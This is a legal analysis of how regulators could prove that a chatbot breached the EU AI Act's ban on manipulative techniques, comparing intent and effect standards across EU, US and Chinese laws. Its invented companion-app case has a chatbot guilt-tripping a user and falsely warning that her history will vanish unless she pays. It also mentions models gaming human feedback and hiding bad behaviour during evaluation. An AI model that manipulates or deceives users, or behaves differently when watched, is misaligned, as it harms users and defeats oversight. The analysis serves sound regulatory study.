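# How regulators could prove that a chatbot used subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques

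## What the ban on manipulative AI says and who enforces it

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans a short list of practices. The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems of any kind that manipulate or deceive people into decisions that cause significant harm. It has applied since 2 February 2025. Chatbots raise an unusual problem of proof because the company that sells a chatbot does not write its replies.

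In an invented case, a woman who lives alone spends most evenings talking to a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. One night, when she types that she is going to bed, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her and that it thought she cared. It then warns her that it will lose all memory of their conversations if she leaves without buying a paid plan. This is false, because the app keeps every user's history whether or not they pay. She stays another hour and buys a subscription. Did the company break the law, and how could a regulator prove it?

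### Where the reply came from

Nobody at the company wrote those words. A chatbot starts with a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies use to build other products. Its developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of human writing, including sales scripts, love letters and novels with clingy partners. People, or other models standing in for them, then score the model's replies, often just by picking the one they like better. These scores serve as a reward signal, and further training on them makes high-scoring kinds of reply more frequent. The company that runs the app then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally do not see. It may also add a memory, which feeds notes from earlier conversations back into the model. When the woman says goodnight, the model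 processes her message along with these instructions and any notes, and generates a reply for her alone, piece by piece.

The guilt might come from the training text, a reward signal that favoured whatever kept people chatting, a system prompt that specifies a devoted persona, or a stored note that she is lonely, and probably from some mixture of these. A regulator who obtains the system prompt can read it, but the other sources take a lot more work to examine.

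### The text and its four conditions

Article 5(1)(a) concerns AI systems that use either subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, the techniques must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

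The main aid to reading this is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved the text on 4 February 2025 but, as heise online's *AI Act in practice* explained at the time, left formal adoption until translators had finished. That came in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a university summary. The guidelines bind no one, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. Still, they are what an enforcer will reach for first. Paragraph 60 of the February text splits the ban into four conditions, and a regulator has to establish every one of them:

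1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Material distortion of a person's or a group's behaviour is the objective of those techniques, or their effect.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to cause it.

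Paragraph 61 also requires a plausible causal link from the technique through the distortion to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a fifth condition, which seems right. A regulator could prove that a chatbot guilt-tripped a user, that the user made an ill-judged purchase and that the user suffered harm, and still lose because it hadn't shown a plausible link between them.

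The goodbye case easily meets the first condition, which covers both providers and deployers. A provider is the company that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. A provider based outside the EU is also covered if it offers the app in the EU. The case looks likely to meet the second condition, though it is hard to say what "purposefully" requires when a model picked up the behaviour in training. To show that the third is met, the regulator needs some reason to think that she would otherwise have gone to bed without paying.

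The fourth is the hardest to show. One subscription fee is not much money. In paragraph 88, the European Commission illustrates psychological harm with a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with possible harms including suicidal behaviour. A single manipulative goodnight message is far less serious than that, though sending it every evening to someone who is already withdrawing from other people comes much closer.

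Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, companies that offer general-purpose chatbots should not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and the Commission expects them to build in safeguards before launch. Paragraph 57, however, calls for a narrow reading of every prohibition in Article 5, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines. Borderline cases should therefore tend to favor the company. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and that parts of it are highly subjective.

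### Deceptive techniques and unintended errors

The goodbye reply appeals to guilt and makes a false claim about memory. The false claim belongs under the third kind of technique in the ban, "deceptive techniques". The Act doesn't define these, so the Commission defines them in paragraph 70 as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice.

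The words "or the effect" mean that a practice can fall under the ban even if distorting behaviour was not its objective. In the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", it is unclear whether "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive". The Commission treats deception as a separate alternative and drops the adverb. If the Court agrees, the false warning is easier to act against than the guilt trip, because investigators can check the warning against the app's actual storage settings but cannot use those settings to determine whether an expression of loneliness was manipulative.

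Chatbots often produce falsehoods that their developers did not intend, which engineers call hallucinations. In paragraph 73 the Commission accepts that a system which incidentally presents false information "may not be considered to deploy deceptive techniques". This applies particularly when the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards to reduce such errors, and the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. The Commission's wording is more guarded than the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, which describes an exemption for any provider that has communicated the possibility of hallucination. A small-print warning that the chatbot can make mistakes does not look sufficient without the safeguards, and a companion app that people use as a substitute for a therapist may well count as a health context.

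The same paragraph also covers systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance at the task their developers set. The Commission counts this as a deceptive technique whatever the provider intended. One of its examples is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour, and resumes it afterwards.

Roughly, then, a falsehood is an innocent error if it is an accident, and a prohibited technique if training favoured it. If the companion chatbot gets its own memory settings wrong in all sorts of conversations, and tells some users that nothing will ever be lost, hallucination is a good explanation. It is a poor one if the false warnings cluster when people try to leave and nearly always point towards staying or paying. Telling the two apart takes many conversations, of which the woman's transcript is only one.

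Since August 2026, the Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to software. This notice helps against impersonation, and the Commission regards it as a mitigating measure, but also accepts that a deceptive technique can distort behaviour despite it. The company might reply that the woman knew she was talking to software, but she could know that and still not know that the warning about her history was untrue.

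### Who enforces the ban

The ban was law for eighteen months before active enforcement began. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing it together with national authorities on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, divides the work between them. Paragraph 53 of the Commission's guidelines, which leaves companies' AI systems to national authorities, predates the amendment and should be read with caution.

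Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office has exclusive competence over an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. National market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints to police products on its market, remain responsible for most other systems.

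If ChatGPT sent the reply in the goodbye case, only the AI Office could pursue OpenAI under the ban, because OpenAI both trains the model and sells the product. If a start-up in Lisbon made the companion app and rented its model from an unrelated American developer, a national authority would handle the case. The same is true of most companion apps built on another company's model. But if the start-up's chatbot were a feature inside a designated social network, the AI Office would handle the case.

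In the Lisbon version, the habit of guilt-tripping people who say goodbye may come from training in which the start-up had no part. The national authority can act against the start-up, but only the European Commission oversees the developer's duties as a model provider. Those duties are separate from the ban, but they require providers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks, and the Commission lists harmful manipulation among these. One authority would therefore investigate the reply while another supervised the company that knows how the model learned to give it.

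There are exceptions even where one company makes everything. National authorities still supervise products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as toys and medical devices, so they would supervise a talking doll even if its maker had trained the model. The Omnibus makes similar exceptions for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. National authorities also supervise deployers from outside the provider's group, so a dating site that used OpenAI's chatbot to manipulate people would answer to a national authority for that use. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. If a national authority has good grounds to suspect a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office then has four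 months to announce whether it will use its powers.

### What a breach can cost

A breach of Article 5 carries the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) makes the lower figure the cap. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000, which may do little to deter a companion app that makes its money by keeping lonely people online.

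The Omnibus is ambiguous about the maximum fine for breaching Article 5, and a defence lawyer will notice. One sentence gives the AI Office the full scale of fines, including the tier for Article 5. The next sentence subjects "infringement of any applicable provision" to the tier below, which Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts at €15 million or 3% of turnover. Read literally, the second sentence could lower the maximum for the largest companies. The more sensible reading is that it covers only breaches that no other tier does, but no court has ruled on the question.

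### Where enforcement stands

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a decision, or even an open case, under Article 5(1)(a) against a chatbot. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. News of inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), these concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which had hacked outside organisations. They are not manipulation cases. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests were about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", in remarks that Bot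 Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays from Euronews. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The formal investigations involving Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, concern AI-generated sexualised images, not manipulation. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists the Commission and British and Irish regulators among those investigating. EU legislators have since added bans on such images to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. For these bans, they specified that a provider is responsible for output it never intended if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. They did not add a similar rule to the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a).

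Enforcement capacity is limited at both the EU and national levels. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The woman in the goodbye case can complain at either level, and the AI Office has opened an online tool for complaints. She would first have to find out which company trained the model behind her companion, which the app may not disclose.

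A complaint may also end without any ruling on what the ban means. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogue with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". That remark concerns duties on advanced models, but the Omnibus opens a similar route for chatbots. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The AI Office would have to publish that decision, but could make it without finding that anyone had been manipulated.

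## Laws that require intent and laws that look to effects

If the goodbye case came before a regulator, the company's lawyers would probably first argue that nobody at the company wanted a lonely woman to feel guilty about going to bed, and that nobody knew the chatbot was doing this to people. That argument would win the case under some laws, but under others it would matter, if at all, only when the regulator set the fine.

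An intent standard requires the regulator to prove what the company, or someone in it, meant or knew. Under an effect standard, the regulator only has to prove what a practice does or is likely to do. Laws often fall between the two or combine them in one sentence.

### From aim to mere capability

Lawyers distinguish several mental states. The first four definitions below roughly follow the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a model criminal statute that many US states have drawn on. Each item on the list requires the regulator to prove less than the one before it.

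1. Aim: the company wants the result. A product manager asks for a persona that makes people feel guilty about leaving, so that they stay.
2. Knowledge: the company may not want the result, but is practically certain of it. An analyst has reported that the persona guilt-trips a third of the users who say goodnight, and the company keeps it because it is popular.
3. Recklessness: the company is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Testers called the persona clingy before launch and nobody followed this up.
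4. Foreseeability: nobody at the company thought of the risk, but a careful company would have.
5. Effect: the messages change what users decide, or are likely to, and it does not matter whether anyone could have foreseen this.
6. Capability: the messages could change what some user decides under some conditions, whether or not they ever have.

Only the first three levels depend on what someone actually thought, so a regulator must prove them with emails, minutes or witnesses, or infer them from a pattern. Foreseeability is easier to prove, because published research on similar apps can establish it even if the company kept no records. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day will eventually do almost anything it is capable of, and a law that covered mere capability rather than effect would reach nearly every fluent model on the market.

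### Where existing laws fall

Of the laws compared here, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has the strictest intent standard. The act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. That wording requires more than knowledge, so a company that knew its chatbot sometimes encouraged self-harm but did not want it to would have a decent defence.

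Under the same statute's ban on discrimination, a disparate impact does not by itself prove intent. The manipulation section has no such provision, so the state's attorney general could at least argue that a consistent pattern of replies is enough to infer an aim. Even then, a company can avoid the lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days of notice and documenting the cure.

US federal consumer protection law looks mostly to effects. Its main statute, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers, acting reasonably, about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires intent. But when a company breaks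 one of the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection rules, the agency can seek civil penalties only if the company knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew, that the rule prohibited its conduct.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also does not require intent. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Authorities can stop such a practice without proving intention or negligence. They also do not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, as the European Commission points out in paragraph 80 of its guidelines on the AI Act. The Court of Justice has applied the directive to a single wrong answer that a cable company gave one customer by mistake.

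Laws on companion chatbots instead list prohibited techniques. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques". These include simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, and soliciting purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 24 March 2026, as Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* records, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

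Those two items describe conduct that anyone can look for in a transcript. Others on the list depend on purpose, such as statements "designed to discourage taking breaks" and excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The bill does not specify whether a person must have done the designing. The entire list applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed to minors, so the only clear knowledge requirement concerns the user's age, not manipulation.

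Other states have similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve by the middle of 2026, though it names only eleven. Most require reasonable measures against emotional dependency and manipulation of minors, but they differ on when these measures apply. Some states require operators to check or estimate users' ages, others cover users the operator should reasonably believe are minors, and a few apply the restrictions to everyone to avoid age checks. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that complying with California's companion law, which lacks comparably strong prohibitions on manipulative engagement, does not guarantee compliance in Washington or Oregon.

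China protects adults too. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, which a law firm has translated into Japanese as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They use three kinds of test in one document:

- Article 10 concerns aims. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or lead them into addiction.
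- Article 8 concerns results. It forbids pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids using psychological manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that damage users' lawful interests.
- Article 19 concerns conduct. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by carrying on the conversation.

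The measures cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, which leaves out customer service bots and work assistants. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only to violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm. An order to stop the service is a much greater threat to a large company than the fine.

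| Law | In force | Mental element | What else the regulator must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149, section 552.052 | 1 January 2026 | Aim | Encouragement of self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| US FTC Act, section 5 | Since 1938 for unfair or deceptive practices | None for a violation; knowledge for some civil penalties | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point, or likely to cause substantial, unavoidable and unjustified injury |
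| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general test | December 2007 | None | Lack of professional diligence; likely distortion of the average consumer's economic behaviour |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 | Disputed ("purposefully", then "objective, or the effect") | Distortion of behaviour; significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Washington HB 2225, section 4 | 1 January 2027 | Knowledge that the user is a minor, unless the chatbot is directed to minors | No reasonable measures against the listed techniques |
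| China's interim measures, Article 8(5) and (6) | 15 July 2026 | None stated | Dependence and damaged relationships, or unreasonable decisions and damaged interests |
| China's interim measures, Article 10 | 15 July 2026 | Aim | A prohibited service goal |
| China's interim measures, Article 19 | 15 July 2026 | None stated | An exit request and an obstructed exit |

### The word "purposefully" in the EU ban

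The AI Act's entry in the table is the least clear-cut because of how the wording changed during drafting. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. The final text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, replaces those words with "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" behaviour, so intent to distort is no longer required. But legislators also extended the ban to techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and "purposefully" strongly suggests intent.

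One reading of the ban is that someone at the company must have meant the technique to manipulate. There are good reasons for this company-intent reading. Every word in a statute should add to its meaning, and "manipulative" without "purposefully" would have covered techniques that manipulate by accident. The word "effect" still matters under this reading. If a company deliberately uses guilt to keep people chatting for a few more minutes, and the messages impair their judgment without the company meaning them to, "effect" brings the company within the ban.

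Defence lawyers can also point to the rule on unintended output, which legislators wrote into the new bans on sexualised images in 2026 but left out of the manipulation ban.

On the other reading, "purposefully" describes how a technique works, whatever anyone at the company wanted. A guilt trip that appears whenever users try to leave, and tends to keep them there, would be purposeful in this sense even if it emerged from training. The European Commission favours this reading. In paragraph 67 it defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. In paragraph 69 it adds that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", including systems that learned to manipulate in training. Under paragraphs 76 and 83, the distortion condition does not require intent either.

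The technique reading fits the grammar of Article 5, in which the AI system "deploys" the techniques. The Act's preamble supports this reading less than it seems to. Under Recital 29, the company need not intend significant harm, but a company can intend to manipulate people without intending to harm them. The same recital refers to an "intention to distort behaviour", which suggests that the drafters still gave intent some role.

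Paragraph 57 also requires the bans to be interpreted narrowly, which is hard to reconcile with a reading under which a company can commit the most heavily fined breach in the Act without anyone there knowing. The Commission partly limits the ban's breadth by exempting systems whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. In paragraph 94, the Commission also treats it as particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it.

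Together, these passages turn the ban into something close to a negligence test, the fourth level on the scale. That standard is sensible, but the wording of Article 5 does not set it. The exception is also a little odd, because whether a technique is purposeful should depend on the technique, and a company's precautions do not change what its chatbot wrote to the woman.

A smaller gap concerns the word "effect". The AI Act takes its definition of material distortion almost word for word from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. But the directive covers practices that distort behaviour or are "likely to" do so, while the AI Act applies "reasonably likely" only to the harm. In paragraphs 83 and 84, the Commission still accepts effects that a system is "capable" of producing. A company could fairly object that the Act requires an actual effect.

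The technique reading will probably prevail in the Court of Justice, because the court usually interprets EU statutes according to their purpose. But a regulator that has any evidence of what the company intended would be unwise to rely on that reading alone.

### "Object or effect" in competition law

EU competition law has used a similar pair of words since 1957. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". The Court of Justice treats these as alternatives, so either is enough. An agreement between rivals to fix prices is so plainly harmful by its nature that the European Commission does not have to show that prices rose. When an agreement is less obviously harmful, the Commission must compare the market with how it would have looked without the agreement, which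 can take economists years.

The object of an agreement is also different from anyone's intent. The Court determines the object from the agreement's terms, its aims and its economic and legal context, and it may consider what the parties intended but doesn't have to. This helps the technique reading of the AI Act, because EU judges are already used to identifying the aim of a practice without proving what anyone intended.

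Under Article 101, a regulator that proves an anticompetitive object does not have to prove effects. That shortcut does not carry over to Article 5(1)(a), which, unlike Article 101, has a separate harm condition that applies whether the regulator proves an objective or an effect. The Commission seems to suggest otherwise in paragraph 83, where it calls intent "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition" for the ban to apply. That cannot be literally right, because of the harm condition and because the Commission says in paragraph 84 that a plausible causal link between the technique and its effects on behaviour is "always necessary". Intent can be sufficient only for the part of the distortion condition that concerns objective or effect.

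Another difference is that decades of cases and extensive economic research support putting price-fixing in the object category, which the Court keeps small. There is no comparable record of how goodbye messages affect people. Still, a regulator that finds guilt trips specified in a design document probably does not have to wait until the tactic has worked on someone, as long as it can show that distortion and significant harm are reasonably likely.

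### The case for requiring intent

The argument for an intent standard goes roughly as follows.

1. A lot of perfectly lawful influence changes what people decide. A doctor who frightens a patient into giving up smoking does this, and so does a good advertisement.
2. The size of the change therefore cannot separate manipulation from honest persuasion.
3. What separates them is the persuader's aim, since an honest persuader wants the other person to see the matter clearly.
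4. A company knows its own aims before it launches a chatbot, but cannot predict every effect on millions of strangers.
5. Heavy fines are fair only for conduct that a company could have recognised as forbidden beforehand.
6. The ban should therefore require proof of a manipulative aim.

The first two premises are sound. The Commission accepts that persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason (paragraph 128) and that advertising is not inherently manipulative (paragraph 133). The third premise is weak because paragraph 128 distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by method. A persuader is open about the influence, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it. The warning that the woman's history would disappear was false whatever the company intended, and someone with entirely kind motives can still manipulate people.

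If manipulation differs from persuasion in its methods, the fourth premise is much weaker, because a company can test its chatbot's methods before launch. The fifth premise raises a serious concern about fairness, but a foreseeability test addresses it reasonably well.

An intent standard also gives companies a reason not to check how their chatbots behave. A company that never checks what its chatbot tells people who are leaving has no knowledge for a regulator to prove. US courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but generally only when the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely failing to investigate generally doesn't meet that test.

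Texas's HB 149 gives companies a reason to look for violations. A court may not hold a company liable under the law if the company discovers the violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Read literally, though, this defence does not require the company to fix what it finds.

### The case for looking to effects

The case for an effect standard is that a user loses the same time and money whether a manager planned the manipulative message or the model learned it in training. If the law required intent, manipulation learned in training would be legal, and the company would keep the revenue. The company is also usually better able than its users or the regulator to detect the pattern and train it away, so it should be responsible for the effects.

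None of the laws in the table relies on effects alone. Critics rightly object that such a law would cover any system that influences people, including a chatbot that persuades thousands of users to see a doctor. The EU ban also requires a prohibited technique and significant harm. In paragraph 134, the Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission says the ban does not cover this chatbot because some temporary discomfort is not significant harm.

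The objection has more force against the Commission's use of "capable". In some of a hundred million conversations, an ordinary, well-meant reply will push a fragile person into a bad decision. If one such conversation proved the capability, only the provider's precautions could keep it from being in breach. Companies might respond by making their chatbots so bland that they no longer give firm advice, even when people need it.

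Lists of forbidden techniques avoid arguments about intent and causation, but they can also cover replies that protect the user. If a suicidal teenager types goodbye, a chatbot might reply that it is frightened for her and beg her to stay and call a helpline. On its face, this is simulated distress in response to a user's wish to end the conversation, which the Washington State Legislature's bill lists as a manipulative technique. The same bill requires operators to refer such users to crisis services. A court would surely find a way to excuse the reply, perhaps because the bill requires only reasonable measures from operators, but a program that searches transcripts for the listed techniques would flag it.

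### The goodbye message under each test

The goodbye case fails in Texas because staying up late and buying a subscription are not self-harm, violence or crime. Even an email in which a manager demanded that the chatbot make users feel guiltier would not change that.

In Washington, from January 2027, the message would match at least two items on the list if the user were seventeen. The state would still have to show that the operator knew her age or aimed the app at minors, and that it had not taken reasonable measures. The woman in the example is an adult, so this part of the law does not protect her, but Chinese law would. A regulator in China could argue that typing "I'm going to bed" was a request to leave and that the chatbot obstructed her exit by carrying on the conversation. The regulator would not have to examine anybody's motives or prove that she suffered harm.

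Under the FTC Act and the EU's consumer directive, the false warning about her history is easier to challenge than the guilt trip. The warning was likely to mislead her about something that mattered to her decision to pay, and an honest mistake is no defence. The statement that a chatbot will be lonely does not misstate the terms of the deal, so the FTC would probably have to treat the guilt trip as unfair and show substantial injury.

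Under the AI Act, the manager's email would nearly prove both a purposeful technique and a manipulative objective, though the regulator would still have to show significant harm. Without the email, whether the guilt trip counts as purposeful depends on which reading of "purposefully" the Court adopts. If the company never tested how its chatbot responds to people who say goodnight, that ignorance is its best defence on the company-intent reading. But it weakens the company's case on the technique reading, because the exception for incidental behaviour covers only providers that took appropriate precautions.

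## Whose purpose counts when a model learned the behaviour

Suppose investigators in the goodbye case find no incriminating email in the company's files. Nobody asked for a clingy persona, and the system prompt doesn't tell the model to keep people from leaving, but the model still guilt-trips users who say goodnight. Unless the technique is subliminal or deceptive, Article 5(1)(a) requires it to be "purposefully" manipulative, so the regulator has to identify a purpose. It could look for that purpose in the staff, the company as a whole, the training process or the model's own behaviour.

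### Four kinds of purpose

The most familiar kind of purpose is what staff wanted, and the evidence for it is what they wrote and said in design documents, prompts and messages to colleagues. People seldom write down that they want to manipulate anyone. They are more likely to set a target for longer evening sessions, which a company could also meet without manipulation by making the chatbot more enjoyable to talk to.

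A company can also knowingly tolerate a behaviour that nobody there wanted. Regulators could show this with dated records that someone with the power to act received a test result or a batch of complaints, and that the company then launched the product anyway or left it unchanged. A report that the product lead discussed in a meeting is much stronger evidence than the same report left unread.

Investigators can also examine what training rewarded, by looking at the reward signal, the instructions to the people who scored replies, and the scores themselves. They might take two replies to the same goodnight message, one guilt-tripping and one plain, and check which scores higher. A reward for time spent chatting favours guilt-tripping if it keeps people chatting, even though guilt is not part of the reward. *RLNVR* (2025), which describes a method for training models on real engagement data,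 warns that a model trained on engagement alone may learn to produce sensational or "clickbait" content. A company that trains this way will struggle to argue that such results were unforeseeable. However, the reward shows only which behaviour training encouraged, and the model may not have learned all of it.

Finally, the model's behaviour may have an aim of its own, in the limited sense that a thermostat has one. A thermostat stops the heating once the room is warm, though nobody thinks it has a mind. Regulators could test for a suspected aim by changing the model's situation and checking whether its replies change as they would if it had that aim.

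The staff's goal, the training reward and the aim of the model's replies often differ. For example, staff may want satisfied users, while the reward measures users' approval and the model's replies are aimed at keeping the loneliest users dependent.

### What the Commission attributes to the system

In paragraph 69 of its guidelines, the European Commission describes two ways a system can learn to manipulate without any human intending it. The training data may contain many examples of manipulation, or the model may "game" human feedback by manipulating people into giving it high scores. Under paragraph 82, the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer or "the system itself within the implicit objectives it may pursue". The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's "intended purpose", the use for which the provider offers it. An app advertised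 as a remedy for loneliness can therefore have a manipulative objective even if its manual doesn't mention one.

The legal basis for paragraph 82 is weaker than it appears. The Commission relies on Article 3(1), which defines AI systems partly by their "explicit or implicit objectives". That definition determines which software the Act covers, but it does not establish that an objective learned in training is also the objective of a technique under Article 5. Training also often rewards winning approval, which is different from distorting decisions, the effect the ban addresses.

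*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads the ban in nearly the opposite way. It says that "purposefully" implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose" and that the Act ties manipulation exclusively to human intent. But regulators do not have to prove anything absolutely, and limiting manipulation to human intent contradicts paragraph 69, though the Court of Justice could still adopt that limit.

For manipulation learned from training data, the Commission cites computer scientists rather than lawyers. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four dimensions:

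- Incentive: influencing people in a certain way raises the system's reward in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

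An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee that a model will do so, because training may never produce the behaviour that would have been rewarded. A system could also produce a manipulative message by chance, without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues include intent in their account of manipulation to separate accidents from patterns. During training, a model produces varied replies partly at random, and one of them might be covert, harmful and well rewarded. They would hesitate to call this manipulation unless the system did it consistently. They stress that "intent" here implies nothing about a machine's mind and does not relieve designers of responsibility.

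The goodbye case is hard to call covert, because the woman can see that the chatbot is making her feel guilty. Carroll and colleagues would classify influence as coercion, not manipulation, if the person notices it and does not accept it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses the same framework to interpret "purposefully", treats guilt trips as a classic problem for any definition that depends on hidden influence. The Commission avoids this problem in paragraph 68 by including techniques that people notice but may be unable to resist.

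The philosopher Michael Klenk's "indifference" criterion, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies to chatbots, handles appeals to guilt better. It counts influence as manipulative if the influence aims to be effective and is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. "I'll be lonely without you" gives the woman no real reason to stay up, because the app is not lonely. The criterion fits the Commission's phrase "objectively aim" and does not require secrecy. It also covers much ordinary advertising, so the ban would have to rely mostly on its other conditions to narrow its scope.

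### If the user were staying anyway, would the model still use guilt?

To establish what a model's behaviour aims at, an investigator could use the testable definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Roughly, an agent does something in order to bring about an outcome if some alternative would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. The money was his aim because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, while destroying the car was a side effect because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

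In symbols, let *a* be what the agent did, *b* an alternative, *o* the outcome and *U* the expected value to the agent. The agent intended *o* if, for some *b*:

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*b*, with *o* guaranteed)

The full definition holds the outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent meant to cause it. It also requires the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality, which excludes side effects.

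In an invented example of the goodbye message, training gives one point for each user who stays. Out of every 100 users, a message that uses guilt keeps 60 and a plain goodnight keeps 30, but the guilt annoys enough people that it loses 5 points, so it scores 55 to the plain goodnight's 30. If the 60 users were going to stay regardless of the message, the plain goodnight would score 60 and beat the guilt, so keeping users is the reason for the guilt. If the users were going to become lonelier regardless, the guilt would still win by 55 to 30, so their loneliness is a side effect. This is enough under the Commission's reading of the ban, which does not require anyone, including the system, to intend harm.

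Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent also intends the intermediate steps it needs to reach its goal. A model that impairs someone's judgment to win approval therefore intends the impairment, even though training rewarded only the approval.

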